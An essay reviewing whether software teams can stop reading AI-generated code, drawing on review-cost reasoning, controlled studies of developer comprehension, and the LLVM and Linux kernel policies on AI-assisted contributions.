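In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) withdrew his advice from two years earlier to review every line of generated code. He still wants some review of every change, and a person who "owns the decision" to ship it. But he thinks careful human reading is no longer the only way to review code, or always the best. How quickly a team can stop reading code depends on how hard it is to check code nobody has read, and how hard it is to undo a failure the checks miss. Osmani says he isn't neutral, and his website confirms that he works on Claude Code at Anthropic.

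His two costs suggest a rough rule. Let q be the chance that a change is still faulty after the automatic checks, r the share of those faults that a careful reader would catch, H the cost of a failure and C the cost of reading. Reading is worthwhile if

q × r × H > C

If q is 2%, r is 50% and reading the change costs $100, then reading pays only if a failure would cost more than $10,000. By this rule, a team should read changes to its payroll system but could skip reading most changes to an internal dashboard.

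The rule counts only the faults that reading prevents, but review has other benefits. Osmani cites a 2013 Microsoft study in which developers said they reviewed code mainly to find defects. However, only 14% of the 570 review comments that the researchers classified were about defects. In the others, reviewers taught colleagues something, shared background, suggested better approaches or upheld the team's norms. Defects could still account for most of the benefit, because one comment that prevents an outage may be worth a hundred about style. But an automatic reviewer that finds every defect would not by itself maintain the team's shared understanding.

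According to Osmani, a person at Anthropic still approves each change after the automatic review and decides how closely to read it. Since Anthropic introduced the automatic reviewer, the share of changes that receive substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%, and engineers mark less than 1% of its findings as incorrect. The last figure covers false alarms but not missed faults, which were common when Anthropic tried the reviewer on past incidents.

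In February 2026 StrongDM, a company that sells access-control software, described a small team whose rules forbade people to write or review code. The team wrote stories about what users should be able to do, hid them from the coding agents, and judged the software by how often it did what the stories described. It also built imitations of services such as Slack and Jira so that it could safely run many trials. This is the company's own account of its method, and it includes no measurement of how often the software fails.

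*Stop Reading AI-Generated Code. Start Verifying It*, by the pseudonymous programmer choutos (2026), lists other substitutes for reading code. In property-based testing, software generates hundreds of inputs and checks that a rule holds for each, such as that the shares of a bill add up to the total. Teams can also run generated code in a sandbox, where it can't reach the network or other programs' files, or compare its results with those of the program it replaces. choutos thinks code that meets enough such constraints is "almost certainly correct", which is too strong because the constraints cover only what somebody thought to specify. They also don't help anyone learn how the program works.

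### What experiments have found

Researchers have begun to measure how much understanding developers lose when a model writes their code. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial in which 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on the library without AI.

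Those with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average and weren't significantly faster. The paper and Anthropic's summary both give the gap as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The gap was largest for questions about debugging and smallest for questions about reading code. One likely reason is that people without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them. Both researchers had ties to Anthropic, which sells coding tools, but the result hardly favours the company. But the quiz measured how well people had learned a library, not whether they understood the code they had just produced.

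*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested that more directly. The 35 participants, who included students, academics and professional developers, each wrote one short Java function by hand and another with the help of a small chat model. The researchers then secretly planted four faults in each function and asked the participants to find them. They also gave each participant a function written by someone else, with five planted faults.

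| | Written by hand | Written with the model | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to write | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

Using the model saved participants about ten minutes of writing and added half a minute of searching for faults. But they missed 20% of the faults in code they had written with the model, compared with 11.5% in code they had written by hand. The functions were short and recently written. Of the faults participants found in their handwritten code, they found 59% by remembering the original, compared with 34% for code written with the model. Since people forget code over the months, some of the advantage of writing it by hand probably fades.

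The results partly answer Spinellis. Participants who rated their understanding higher found faults faster, so their self-ratings were somewhat informative. But 18 of the 33 who gave ratings rated their understanding of both functions the same, and ten admitted checking the generated code only superficially. One said, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

Developers who use coding agents may understand their code even less, because agents leave them less to do. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues with 54 students. Those who built a website with a coding agent could answer far fewer questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot.

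*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one developer's use of AI affects the next developer who works on the code. The experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without AI. Others then extended one of these solutions, assigned at random, without AI. They took about as long and produced code of about the same quality whether or not the first developer had used AI. The experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common, and Borg worked for CodeScene, which sells the tool the researchers used to measure quality.

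These experimental results are compatible. Code written with AI seems to have been about as easy for other developers to work with as code written without it, but the person who produced it knew less about it. A team would therefore lose the most from using AI when the same people maintain the code for years, and the least when new people were going to take it over anyway.

Surveys offer weaker evidence. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes one that found coding agents have moved the bottleneck to debugging, understanding and maintaining code. That may be true, but Undo, which commissioned the survey, sells software for finding the causes of failures.

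### Whether a model can supply understanding on demand

One could reply that developers don't need to understand code in advance, because they can ask a model about it when they need to. Models read code much faster than people do, and developers can check many of the models' answers against the code. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, what people learned seemed to depend on how they used the assistant.

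| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
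| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

These groups are tiny, and people who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn. But a larger experiment points the same way. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), Contractor and Reyes studied 211 people and found that access to an assistant raised scores on a later test, taken without it, by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had asked it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access.

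A model can help people understand code if they ask for explanations and think about the answers, but the code may not contain everything they need to know. Suppose the bill-splitting function charges the extra cents to the first people on the list, and somebody wants the host to pay them instead. A model can find the line to change and check whether another function, such as one that issues refunds, depends on the same order. It may not be able to tell whether anyone wanted that order, since people often don't write such reasons down. If the model that wrote the function chose the order only because it needed one, no such reason exists.

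Storey wants teams to record their reasons when they make a decision, and warns that documentation a model writes afterwards can provide "the appearance of understanding". *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents a prototype in which people build guided routes through a system, linking users' needs and design decisions to the code and tests. AI suggests stops and looks for outdated ones, but people decide what matters and check the links.

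The reply is stronger if models also make the changes, since people might then never need to know how the code works. Naur would have disagreed, because he thought a program's theory could exist only in people's minds. But the problem in his example was that group B's changes didn't fit the design, and one can check for that whether a person or a model makes the changes. In METR's study of older models, maintainers rejected some AI-written changes for ignoring the project's conventions, which is a milder form of group B's failure.

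Models have also made Naur's advice to start afresh much easier to follow. Storey suggests having an agent reimplement a feature, with different tests or a new design, as a way to rebuild understanding. Ginac considers regenerating code useless for this purpose, because Naur's programmers would have formed a new theory by doing the work that an agent now does for them. Who is right probably depends on whether people make the design decisions during the rewrite or just receive a second program that they don't understand.

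Asking later is riskiest in an emergency. Six participants in Oertel and colleagues' study described a spiral in which they pasted an error message into a model, got new code, and got another error. A team that gets into this spiral during an outage needs someone who can work on the problem without the model.

### Understanding code and knowing that it is right

Naur's argument concerns changing and repairing programs. Whether a program does what people wanted is a separate question, which understanding the code doesn't always answer. Joshua Bloch understood binary search, but his version had an overflow bug for about nine years. Conversely, the accountant in Anthropic's study had never used Python but caught a mistake in a script because they knew what the right result was. If a program has a valid proof, developers can know that it meets its specification without reading it.

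People who read the code can notice problems that nobody thought to test for. Someone who knows the business may see that the refund code treats gift cards as cash, or that a sorting function sends customer records to another server. A team that stops reading the code may miss such problems, though it can guard against some of them in other ways, such as using a sandbox that blocks the connection to the other server.

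How much understanding a team needs depends largely on how long the code will be used and how much it will change. For a script that runs once, checking the result is enough. If a payroll system must be updated for ten years of tax law changes, somebody should be able to explain how it works and why it was built that way, even if they haven't read every line.

### Who answers for accepted code

Open-source projects accept code from strangers, so they have had to turn these questions into rules. The LLVM compiler project lets contributors use any tool, but they must read and review everything a model generates before asking anyone else to review it, and they should be able to answer questions about it. The contributor counts as the author and is "fully accountable". The policy also bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without a person's approval, and it forbids using AI on the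 easy problems that the project sets aside for beginners to learn from.

These rules are mainly meant to save reviewers' time, since someone who submits unread code leaves the work of understanding it to a volunteer. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* reports that the project saw a growing number of nuisance contributions made with AI during 2025.

The Linux kernel document *AI Coding Assistants* puts similar duties on people who contribute to the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Every patch needs a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. AI agents must not add this line. The person who adds it must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, and take "full responsibility for the contribution". The document also refers contributors to the *Kernel Guidelines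 for Tool-Generated Content*, which tell them not to submit anything they can't understand and defend.

| | LLVM | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to understand the code | Read and review all of it, and be able to answer questions | Review all of it, understand it and be able to defend it |
| Disclosure about the code | That a substantial amount of it is generated | Which parts a tool produced, and how the contributor tested them |
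| Disclosure about the tool | That the contributor used one | Which tools, and the prompts or a summary of them |
| Duty to understand the model | None | None, but a maintainer may ask how the model was trained |

Both projects thus require contributors to understand the code but not the model. Osmani asks for less, since a person can own the decision to ship code without having read it. The difference makes sense given who has to repair the code. A company that ships unread code has to fix it, so it can decide how much risk to take. A stranger who sends a patch to the kernel may never return, leaving the maintainers responsible for the code. Accountability also isn't enough for the maintainers, because a contributor who accepts the blame for a bug may still be unable to fix it.

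The kernel developers have found it harder to agree on what people should disclose about the model. Their policy, which first appeared with Linux 7.0, asked for an "Assisted-by" tag on patches made with AI, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The tag originally named the model. In July 2026, Brauner proposed dropping the model's name in the patch *coding-assistants* (2026), arguing that it gave companies free advertising and added "little or no useful information". By September, the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* asked only for "Assisted-by: LLM".

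Some developers wanted to remove the tag. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected in the thread *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* that it was already useful for many patches, and wrote, "We want to know if a LLM is being used." *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reported that the developers decided in October to remove the requirement anyway, and the early November version of the policy no longer contains it. According to a report by the Linux news site LWN, quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. But contributors should now put this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, instead of the permanent record of changes.

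Brauner has a point, since reviewers learn little from a model's name unless they know how often that model makes mistakes in kernel code. But finding that out requires somebody to record which patches came from which model and count the faults that turn up later. LPAR, which is hostile to the change, complains that nobody will now be able to tell easily whether generated code introduced a defect. Researchers could still search the old cover letters, but that would be much harder than if the tag naming the model had stayed in the record of changes.
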